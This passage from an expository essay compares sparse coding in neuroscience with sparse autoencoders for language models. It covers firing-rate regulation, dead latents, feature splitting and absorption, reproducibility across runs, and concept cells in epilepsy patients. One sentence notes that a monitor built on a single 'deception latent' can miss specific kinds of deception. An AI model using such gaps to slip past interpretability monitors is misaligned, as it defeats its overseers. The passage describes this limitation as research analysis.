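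Dictionaries that describe photographs about equally well can therefore contain different units, depending on a rule about how often each unit is active. This is a problem for the recovery test, and reconstruction error would not help an analyst choose between the dictionaries.

Histogram equalisation needs a record of every atom's past coefficients, so Perrinet also tried a simpler rule that needs only the share of patches pᵢ for which the network chooses atom i. It multiplies the atom's overlap by

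log pᵢ / log p₀,

where p₀ is the target share. With a target of 3.1%, an atom that appears in 10% of codes has its overlaps multiplied by 0.66, and one that appears in 0.5% has them multiplied by 1.53. This worked almost as well as histogram equalisation by the same cost. A cruder rule, which blocks any atom whose recent use is too far above the target, did only slightly better than Olshausen and Field's.

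The argument for using all atoms equally is that if it always takes log₂ 676, or about 9.4 bits, to specify which atom is active, the code carries the most information when all atoms are equally likely to be active. But this argument doesn't depend on how common the things in the photographs are.

### What an equal-use rule implies

Suppose a network has 50 units, exactly one fires for each input, and each unit has to fire for 2% of inputs. For simplicity, every input contains one concept.

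| How often the concept occurs | Units it takes up | What each unit responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 5 | A fifth of the concept's appearances |
| 2% of inputs | 1 | The whole concept |
| 0.5% of inputs | A quarter of one | This concept and others that fill the remaining 1.5% |

The rule doesn't specify how to divide the common concept. If that concept is "dog", each of the five units might respond to a group of similar-looking dogs, and some of these groups might be real breeds. But poodles would have a unit to themselves only if they happened to make up about 2% of inputs. Each unit would respond to only one dog in five, so none would pass the response test for "dog". The shared unit would fail the test for each of its rare concepts because most of its activity would come from the others.

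How often each concept appears would also affect the recovery test. If dogs dropped from 10% of the photographs to 2%, one unit would be enough for them. The thresholds of the other four would fall until those units responded to something else. Two networks could therefore learn different units from photographs of the same concepts in different proportions. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the most important factor was which combinations of values ever occurred.

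Even if several units can fire at once, it still takes at least five units that each respond to 2% of inputs to cover a concept that appears in 10%. But a network can also represent a common concept by the absence of firing.

Földiák's second test shows signs of both effects. The network had 16 units and received 82 printed characters, each as often as it occurs in an English text. More common characters activated fewer units, and the number ranged from none to four. As 伊達 describes, the 82 characters shared only 48 patterns, although 16 on-off units can form 65,536. The letters k, B, R and F all activated the same two units. The threshold rule may not be the only reason they shared a pattern, because all four letters have an upright stroke on the left and look somewhat alike.

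This sharing lost very little information by the usual measure, since the code kept 4.22 of the average 4.34 bits per character. But it did not distinguish R from B. Rare concepts contribute so little to an average that a network can lose some of them completely and still score well.

No experiment appears to have tested the equal-use prediction directly, by making one concept more common and counting its units while every unit keeps the same target firing rate. The closest is a simulation in *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* (Asabuki and Fukai, 2025). Its spiking neurons become less excitable when their recent membrane voltage has been high. The network learned five stimuli, one more frequent than the others, and a separate group of neurons formed for each.

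In Asabuki and Fukai's network, the more often a stimulus occurred, the larger its group of neurons became, although the group grew less than proportionally. Those neurons also fired faster when the network later ran without input, and group size and firing rate together closely matched the stimulus's frequency. A strict equal-rate rule would have prevented the faster firing, so only group size could have reflected the frequency. The network regulates voltage history, not firing rate, so the result supports only the general idea that common things attract more units.

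### Do neurons share a target rate?

There is good evidence that neurons regulate their activity, but much less that they all regulate it towards the same rate.

Gina Turrigiano and colleagues altered excitatory or inhibitory signalling among neurons in a dish. The neurons responded by changing the size of the currents at their excitatory synapses, a response called synaptic scaling. According to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, scaling takes hours to days in rodents. That is slow enough to stabilise a neuron's firing rate without disturbing the fast changes that carry information.

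Multiplying all of a neuron's inputs by the same factor doesn't change which inputs it prefers. In a simple model neuron, halving the inputs has the same effect as doubling the threshold, so Zylberberg and DeWeese compare this scaling with SAILnet's threshold rule. Scaling could still affect what a neuron represents, as a threshold does, by changing which inputs activate the neuron and so drive its learning.

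Neurons in living animals also recover their activity. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes recordings by Keith Hengen and colleagues from the visual cortex of young rats before and after the researchers closed one eye. Average firing dropped sharply in the part of the cortex that depends on that eye, then returned to its earlier level while the eye was still closed. Individual neurons also returned to their own average rates, which had been stable before the closure.

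Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, followed single neurons in adult mice after removing an eye. Only a fraction of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons did not. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to be active together before the operation.

Average firing rate may not be the quantity that neurons regulate. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Spike Rate within Bursts in Two Distinct Preparations*, Lakhani, Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues (2024) blocked a class of receptors for the transmitter GABA in cultured mouse neurons and in the spinal cords of chick embryos. In the cultures, the overall spike rate varied considerably afterwards, while the rate within bursts of spikes was more stable. If a neuron regulates only its rate within bursts, it could burst as often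 as its preferred input appears, and regulation would not fix the share of inputs it responds to.

Cortical firing rates also vary widely between neurons. Zylberberg and colleagues cite measurements from auditory cortex in which average rates followed a log-normal distribution (the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve), so most neurons fired slowly and a few fired many times faster. Another group found an exponential distribution, which is also broad. This variation seems at first to rule out a common target rate for all neurons.

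Giving every unit in SAILnet the same target firing rate does not by itself make their average rates equal. When Zylberberg and colleagues stopped the learning and measured average rates, the rates were roughly log-normally distributed. Learning adjusts the units' thresholds in steps, so they never settle exactly. At any moment some are too low and others too high, and stopping the learning freezes them there. Smaller learning steps narrowed the spread. Chance in the choice of test images didn't explain it, because it remained however many images the team used. The shape of the distribution also depended on the contrast of the test images. When the team reduced the contrast to a third, many units had rates near zero, and an exponential curve fitted about as well as a log-normal one.

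Hengen's recordings seem to contradict this explanation. If the spread comes from thresholds wandering around a common target, a fast neuron should sometimes become a slow one. But Hengen's neurons kept their own rates and returned to them after a large disturbance. The wide spread and the return to individual rates suggest that each neuron has its own target.

Giving each neuron its own target firing rate would make the quota less strict. A concept that occurs in 10% of inputs could have a single neuron with a high target, and one that occurs in 0.5% could have a neuron with a low target. This works only if the targets match how often the concepts occur. Targets fixed before learning would still force some concepts to split across neurons or share one, though the divisions would be less regular.

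Target firing rates that change with experience could adapt to the concepts neurons represent. *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning* models populations whose targets move towards a point halfway between the population's current activity and a second variable that follows activity. If activity stays high, the target eventually rises to match it. A neuron with such a target could represent a common concept without sharing it with other neurons. But the model gives targets to whole populations during conditioning, and it doesn't test whether single neurons adapt this way to what they represent.

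### Regulation without a target rate

Neurons may not need target rates. Mayzel and Schneidman (2024), in *Homeostatic synaptic normalization optimizes learning in network models of neural population codes*, modelled recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Their networks estimate the probability of each spike pattern across 50 neurons. Each network has up to a few hundred units between its input and output, and each unit receives signals from about five randomly chosen neurons. Learning changes the strengths of these connections.

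In one version, the total strength of the connections into each unit stays fixed, so strengthening one connection weakens the others. In another, each connection has its own maximum. Mayzel and Schneidman compared the two on 100 groups of neurons, giving both the same total strength. The version with a fixed total predicted better over a wide range of strengths, and the two performed equally well only when the available strength was very large. This is probably because a fixed total moves strength from unimportant connections to important ones.

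The fixed total also regulated firing. Firing rates differed less between units when the total was lower, and networks with different totals started at very different average rates but ended at similar ones. The model doesn't specify a rate for any unit, so a unit that detects a common pattern can fire more often than one that detects a rare pattern. This removes the pressure to split common concepts across units or combine rare ones in one unit.

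Sparse, well-regulated units can predict a population's activity accurately without being the units that produced it. Mayzel and Schneidman also tried fixing the total strength of the connections out of each neuron, or of all connections in the network. The networks predicted activity about equally well but learned different sets of units. In another test, they generated artificial data from a network whose wiring they knew. Models with random wiring fitted the data almost as well as models with the true wiring.

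### Do remedies for dead latents impose a quota?

In a sparse autoencoder, units that never learn are called dead latents, and the cause is much the same as in Perrinet's network. Training changes a weight according to how a small adjustment to it would affect the loss. If a latent stays at zero for every input, small adjustments to its weights don't affect the loss, so the weights don't change.

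Resampling periodically gives new weights to latents that have not fired for a long time during training, typically aiming them at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. An auxiliary loss instead trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This gives their weights an effect on the loss, so they can start learning again. A third remedy limits how many inputs any one latent can be active for, which leaves more for the others.

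Resampling and auxiliary losses impose only a minimum firing rate. Suppose a latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Latents that fire on 10% of tokens and latents that fire on one token in a million both meet that standard, so nothing forces a common concept to be split across several latents or a rare concept to share a latent with others.

A minimum firing rate can still remove latents for the rarest concepts. If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens on average, a latent that detects it perfectly has about a 90% chance of staying silent over any 10 million tokens. Resampling would then overwrite it even though it works. Templeton and colleagues also used 10 million tokens to count dead latents, so a few of those may have detected rare concepts.

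A limit on how often each latent can be active splits common concepts across several latents. If no latent can be active for more than 2% of inputs, a concept that appears in 10% of them needs at least five latents, but one that appears in 0.5% can still have its own. Perrinet's comparison includes a rule of this kind, which blocks overused atoms.

A minimum and a maximum on how often a unit is active amount to Földiák's quota only when they are equal. A designer could impose such a quota by making every latent active for exactly 20 of the 1,000 inputs in each batch. This would leave no dead latents, but it would split common concepts and merge rare ones. Different limits for different latents would reduce the splitting and merging, as individual targets might in neurons, but the designer would have to guess how common the network's concepts are before finding them.

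The usual sparsity penalty adds up activity over all latents, regardless of how they share it, so it doesn't set a quota for how active each latent should be. If several latents in an ordinary sparse autoencoder divide a common concept between them, firing-rate regulation is therefore unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the dictionary had spare latents, and describing the concept in finer detail reduced the reconstruction error more than anything else they could have learned.

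## Feature splitting: how the size of the dictionary changes its units

A dictionary with spare latents can describe a common concept in finer detail. Visual cortex likewise has many spare neurons. Signals from the eyes reach V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). According to *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields*, the LGN of a higher mammal has roughly 1 to 4 million neurons and V1 has roughly 100 to 1,000 million, at least 25 times as many.

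The ratio can be much higher locally. A hypercolumn is a piece of V1 about half a millimetre across that handles one small part of the visual field. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* calculates that, slightly away from the centre of gaze, each hypercolumn gets signals from only about ten magnocellular cells, one of the main cell types in the LGN. Each hypercolumn there covers about 1/16 of a square degree, and the LGN has about 140 to 160 of these cells per square degree. In *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, the V1 layer that receives these signals has about 4,000 neurons per hypercolumn.

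V1 is probably not a dictionary with 400 times as many atoms as inputs, though. Many of its neurons have similar tuning, and a quarter of the neurons in that layer are inhibitory. V1 also represents movement, which a dictionary for still images leaves out.

### What extra atoms do in an image dictionary

In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland trained dictionaries of different sizes on patches of photographs. After filtering, each patch had about 100 independent dimensions. A dictionary of 100 atoms learned the familiar short edges and stripes, most of them about equally selective for width and orientation. The larger dictionaries had about 2.5, 5 and 10 times as many atoms. In the largest and sparsest, the atoms fell into three distinct families: long thin ridges, round blobs with no orientation, and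 gratings of repeated stripes. Enlarging the dictionary and making the code sparser both pushed the atoms toward these families.

When an atom is active, and so what it represents, depends on the other atoms in the dictionary as well as its own pattern. For example, a blob can overlap substantially with a long edge, but its coefficient stays at zero if a ridge describes the edge better. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that blobs therefore encode corners, junctions and the ends of lines. Without the ridges, the same blob might also encode parts of edges.

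*Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) reports that the new kinds of atom appear as the dictionary approaches ten times the number of dimensions. They describe images just as accurately with less total activity, but remove noise only modestly better. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* reports a similar result with a different learning rule. Receptive fields became more diverse when the network grew from 50 to 1,000 neurons.

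### Splitting in sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) first described feature splitting in language models. One of its dictionaries had a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a larger dictionary had three latents in its place. One responded to letters in base64 text, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ASCII text. Similarly, where smaller dictionaries had latents for mathematics in general, larger ones had latents for particular kinds.

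Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter, which is easy to check. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Neither covers the whole concept, but an analyst who finds both can combine them.

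To count splits automatically, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the most useful latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the classifier's score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Chanin and colleagues also found a more troubling pattern, in which a latent that appears to detect words starting with S fires on most of them but not on "short". A different latent, which detects "short" in its various forms, fires on that word instead.

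The "short" latent also supplies the missing spelling information. Its atom points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's atom does, but the latent is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes roughly as much. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its atom. They call this pattern feature absorption.

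The sparsity penalty favors absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates absorption with a general latent for words that start with L and a specific latent for "lion". Let g be the direction for "starts with L" and s the direction for everything specific to "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. In this example, most words that start with L have no latent of their own, so g alone represents them, while "lion" is g + s. If every atom must have length 1, two dictionaries can rebuild both g and g + s exactly.

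| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| General atom | g | g |
| Specific atom | s | (g + s)/√2 |
| Activity on other L words (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activity on "lion" (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Total activity on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |

The merged latent reduces total activity by 0.59 every time "lion" appears, with no loss of accuracy. It also reduces the number of active latents from two to one, so dictionaries that limit this number also favor absorption. The encoder can easily produce the merged code. If the general latent's weights are g − s, its input is 1 for the other L words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "lion".

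Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result without fixing the atoms' length, so the merged atom is g + s and total activity falls from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one feature so that it occurred only when another did, and the SAE learned a merged latent, even though it had the right number of latents.

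This is consistent with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which requires samples of every possible set of active variables. That condition fails here because "lion" never occurs without "starts with L". Dorrell and colleagues similarly found that neurons that save energy can mix two variables if certain combinations of their values never occur.

Absorption can also be partial. In another simulation, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time instead of always. The general latent had an activity of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred. So one latent can weaken another even when their concepts don't form a strict hierarchy.

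### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to read each word's first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for words that the classifier got right even though every latent for that letter was inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the classifier got right.

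Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The rate was higher in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and higher in sparser dictionaries. It showed no obvious pattern across layers. The true rate is probably higher, because this measure misses cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where several specific latents together represent the general feature.

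Making a dictionary less sparse reduces absorption but causes false positives. The first-letter latents missed many words they should have detected when few latents were active, and fired on words that started with other letters when many were active. None of the dictionaries matched the ordinary classifier.

An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent. Someone who uses a single deception latent to monitor a model could miss the specific kinds of deception that have their own latents, and in a large dictionary these may include the most common kinds.

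### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, the latent carries information that was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

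Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 when two latents point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the dictionary of 768. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved it.

One of the 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error was 2.70 when this latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Part of the smaller dictionary's error therefore comes from missing features, which splitting alone would not explain.

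Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues' explanation is that a larger dictionary has room for a "blue square" latent, which replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square". One active unit then represents what would otherwise take two, as in Johnston and colleagues' mixed codes. The reduction in active units is the same as for "lion", but here neither variable implies the other.

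Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This second SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, and about four were active for each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The last of these is what absorption would leave in the atom. The atom for rugby included sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland.

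GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of an atom's meta-latents and picked the matching latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-latents explained only about 55% of the variation in the atoms, so the decompositions are incomplete. A latent's concept is also no less real because the latent can be divided into parts. For example, most parts of an Einstein latent would describe Max Planck almost as well, but a latent that responds only to Einstein still picks out a real person.

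### Do the same features come back?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They paired the latents one to one twice, first by encoder weights and then by atoms, each time maximizing the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

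Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did dictionaries that allowed more latents to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. Absorption is worse when fewer latents are active, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the low overlap. The type of SAE also matters. Earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents shared, using smaller dictionaries and penalizing total activity instead of fixing the number of active latents.

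Some latents without a match had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. So a latent can do well on part of the response test and still fail the recovery test.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The overlap was higher than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were half the size and latents only needed similar atoms to count as matching.

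Stable and unstable latents differed in what they detected. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Removing unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fair, since these fired about 2.4 times less often.

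However, although few of the unstable latents reappeared individually, together they covered much the same subspace in each run. The latents from one run are therefore roughly mixtures of those from another, as in the earlier example of redness and size. Retraining can confirm that a subspace of the model's activity is real without showing which directions within it are the right units.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. But the training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

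Similar atoms may have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched latents from different runs affect the output in the same way. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Does more data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

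| Training tokens | Shared latents, fixed average number active | Shared latents, penalty on total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most latents still had no close match. An analyst who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore stop long before the latents settle. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

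These figures don't measure how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, these shared index numbers would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs that started from different weights would probably share even fewer latents.

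### Nested categories and continuous variables

Splitting has at least two causes, and what the new latents represent depends on the cause. A broad category may contain narrower ones. In the base64 example, the boundary between letters and digits exists whether or not a dictionary has latents for them. Splitting can also divide a continuous variable, such as temperature or colour, that has no such boundaries. A quota on unit use would be another cause, but ordinary SAEs have none.

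Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents several such variables along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activity from its typical value for Wednesday to its typical value for Thursday, the model's answers also changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the loop as a whole passes the use test.

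An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane that contains the loop, and their activities change with the variable. Or many latents can each respond to a short stretch of the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Units in image dictionaries tile orientation, and some neurons in the temporal lobe may tile regions of a space of objects.

A simple calculation shows why spare latents make tiling more likely. Take a circle of radius 1 and evenly spaced atoms of length 1, with only the closest atom active at a time.

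| Latents on the circle | Range each one covers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. If two latents could be active at once, four would be enough to rebuild every point exactly, but their total activity would average 1.27, compared with just under 1 for 16 tiles. A sparsity penalty can therefore favour the tiles, and there is no natural number of tiles to use. A latent that covers 22.5° of a colour circle responds to a real range of colours, but the edges of that range depend on the size of the dictionary.

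Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, with redundant latents that partly overlap. On artificial data with known manifolds, the SAE represented each manifold with a compact group of latents only when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer active, it split the manifolds across unrelated groups of latents. With many more, redundant latents fired together and each became less specific.

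They suggest that tiling also helps explain why features differ between runs, since two SAEs can place their tiles at different points. This seems right, but a circle alone would not produce many unmatched latents. Even with only four evenly spaced atoms in each run, an atom is never more than 45° from its nearest counterpart, so their similarity is at least about 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold. On manifolds that occupy more dimensions, atoms can be further from their counterparts. For instance, with six atoms pointing both ways along three axes, an atom in a rotated copy can be 55° from its nearest counterpart, with a similarity of only 0.58.

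A tiled variable is hard to find by looking at one latent at a time, so Bhalla and colleagues modelled which pairs of latents tended to fire together and which tended to exclude each other. On their artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true manifolds.

### Nested dictionaries

For nested categories, one remedy is to train several dictionary sizes at once. In a Matryoshka SAE, each dictionary is the first part of the next larger one, and each has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Ghosh and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs with five nested dictionaries. When the largest has 16,384 latents, the smallest has 512, the next has 1,536, and more than half of the latents appear only in the largest.

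Suppose the general latent for "starts with L" is in the first group and the latent for "lion" is in the second. If the general latent does not fire on "lion", the first group cannot represent the word, and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption would still lower total activity by 0.59, but this outweighs the added error only if the sparsity penalty is very heavy.

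This should also make latents more reproducible, because swapping a general latent with a specific one now changes the training loss. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which ordering the latents this way improved consistency between runs.

But nested training doesn't help when both latents are in the same group, because every dictionary that contains one also contains the other. The designer also has to choose the group sizes in advance. The first group tends to contain whatever reduces the error most, which favours common, strong features and might exclude a rare but general concept.

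### Sparsity over blocks

For continuous variables, the remedy is to use a different unit, as Fel and colleagues did with their blocks of directions. When a block is active, all its directions can vary freely, so one block can represent a whole loop.

The method measures a block's activity by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. A block with coefficients 3 and 4 has a length of 5, and so does one with coefficients 5 and 0. An ordinary penalty on total activity would be 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so it favours aligning one direction with the data. Penalising length instead favours no particular set of axes within a block. The method therefore doesn't try to find a meaningful direction for each latent, but a block can still pass the recovery test if retraining changes only the axes inside it.

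Fel and colleagues found blocks for lighting and for shadows in DINOv3, a vision model, that held across different objects. An ordinary SAE had separate latents for a rabbit's ears and face. The blocks also showed structure within the face, with the eyes and nose in different regions of one block. Moving along such structures in an image generator let the researchers control the pictures it produced.

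The designer must also choose the block size, and reconstruction error is a poor guide because larger blocks reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared how much information each method needed to describe the activations, including the information needed to specify the remaining error. Blocks needed less than single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. A fixed block size will still be too large for some concepts and too small for others.

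### Can several levels of detail all be correct?

It may be a mistake to look for one right dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe finding features as looking for useful ways to divide a model's activity into categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, a latent for animals in a small dictionary and a latent for lions in a large one can both match real concepts.

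*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by treating a concept as a set of examples. Each latent also defines a set, made up of the inputs that activate it. The inputs that activate several latents at once form a smaller set. Ordering these sets by which contain which allows for both broad and narrow concepts. It also allows one latent to take part in several concepts and one concept to involve several latents.

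Adding latents can't always isolate the concept an analyst wants. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of SAE, no combination of active latents can separate a concept from everything else if other examples lie between examples of the concept. If the activations for dogs surrounded those for wolves, any combination that covered all the dogs would also include the wolves, however many latents the dictionary had. They note that this is especially likely with hierarchical concepts, where a narrow category has to be separated from the rest of a broader one.

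If we accept concepts at several levels of detail, splitting looks much less like an error, but absorption still looks like one. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" is also a set of examples, and in Zhang and colleagues' terms it counts as a concept that a latent has learned. If any set counts, every latent matches something, and finding a match tells us very little. The set needs further support, such as reappearing when the SAE is retrained or predicting what the model does. The exception for "short" doesn't predict what the model does, since the model treats "short" as a word that starts with S.

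## What single neurons in the human temporal lobe respond to

Concept cells seem to respond to sets of inputs that people already have names for, such as all the pictures of one actress. They lie in the human medial temporal lobe, a group of structures that includes the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex. People need these structures to remember facts and events.

### Recording from patients with epilepsy

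Nearly all the evidence about concept cells comes from patients with epilepsy that drugs can't control. Surgeons implant electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures start, and patients can volunteer for experiments during that time. Medical needs alone determine where the electrodes go. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode pick up spikes from nearby neurons, and software then sorts the spikes by shape. Each group counts as one unit, but many are "multi-units" that mix spikes from several neighbouring neurons.

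For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units) in eight patients. In a screening session, patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. In a later testing session, they saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had activated at least one unit. A unit counted as responding if it fired at least two spikes and its firing was more than five standard deviations above its average baseline.

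Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 responded mainly to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. The most famous unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It fired weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures. These included pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, which strictly count against the unit on the response test because she is in them.

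A unit in another patient responded to the actress Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and in her Catwoman costume, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name, which looks nothing like her face. A multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The patient presumably confused the two buildings because they look alike, so their similar appearance could explain the response to both. The response to the words is better evidence that the signal depended on what the patient thought the building was.

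Such general responses were rare. The researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions, but only eight units responded to both an individual and the matching name and to no other names.

### Names, repeated pictures and thoughts

*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) added spoken names and found neurons that responded to the same person in pictures, writing and speech. Such responses could form within a day or two, so the brain does not need to set aside a cell in advance for everyone a person might meet.

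Six presentations per picture are too few to tell whether a neuron responds equally to different pictures of one person. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each picture 30 times. They presented each identity as three photographs, a written name and a name spoken by a computer. Of 450 units, 35 responded to a total of 47 identities. For 77% of these identities, the unit tended to respond to different photographs of the same person. For 28%, it also responded to both the written and the spoken name.

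The responses were close to all-or-nothing. For 33 of the 35 units, a statistical decoder could detect whether a preferred identity was present from the number of spikes on a single presentation. For 28 units, it could not distinguish between the stimuli that made the unit respond. Neurons in the visual cortex usually respond more strongly to some views of an object than to others, but these cells seem to discard much of that detail.

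This uniformity makes a unit harder to interpret if it responds to several people, as seven of the 35 did. Rey and colleagues compared their results with earlier recordings in which pictures of two different people activated the same unit. Response strength differed significantly in 14% of those pairs, and in 20% of pairs that showed the same person twice. A later neuron that only counted such a unit's spikes could detect that one of the unit's people was present, but usually couldn't distinguish between them.

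A concept cell can also respond when its concept is no longer in view. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), patients compared two pictures shown one after the other, for instance to decide which object was bigger. One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. If a picture of a strawberry followed, the neuron fired again while the strawberry was shown, about 400 milliseconds later than its usual response. It did not fire again when the patient only had to count red crosses between the pictures.

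Of the 61 concept cells in that experiment, 33 behaved this way. Across the whole group, the late response appeared when patients were asked about the objects themselves, but not when they judged which picture was brighter. "Thinking about the tie" describes the neuron's activity better than "responding to ties and strawberries", which is what an experimenter would have concluded from the screen alone.

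### How many concepts one cell responds to

Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued in the original paper that the Jennifer Aniston unit was not evidence for grandmother cells, although it is often taken as such. Some units responded to two different people or things, though most of these were multi-units, which could have combined two neurons that each responded to one. The session also tested only a tiny fraction of what a patient could recognise. Their best argument was that if each neuron responded to only one thing, a set of about 90 pictures would almost never include it, yet they did find pictures that units responded to.

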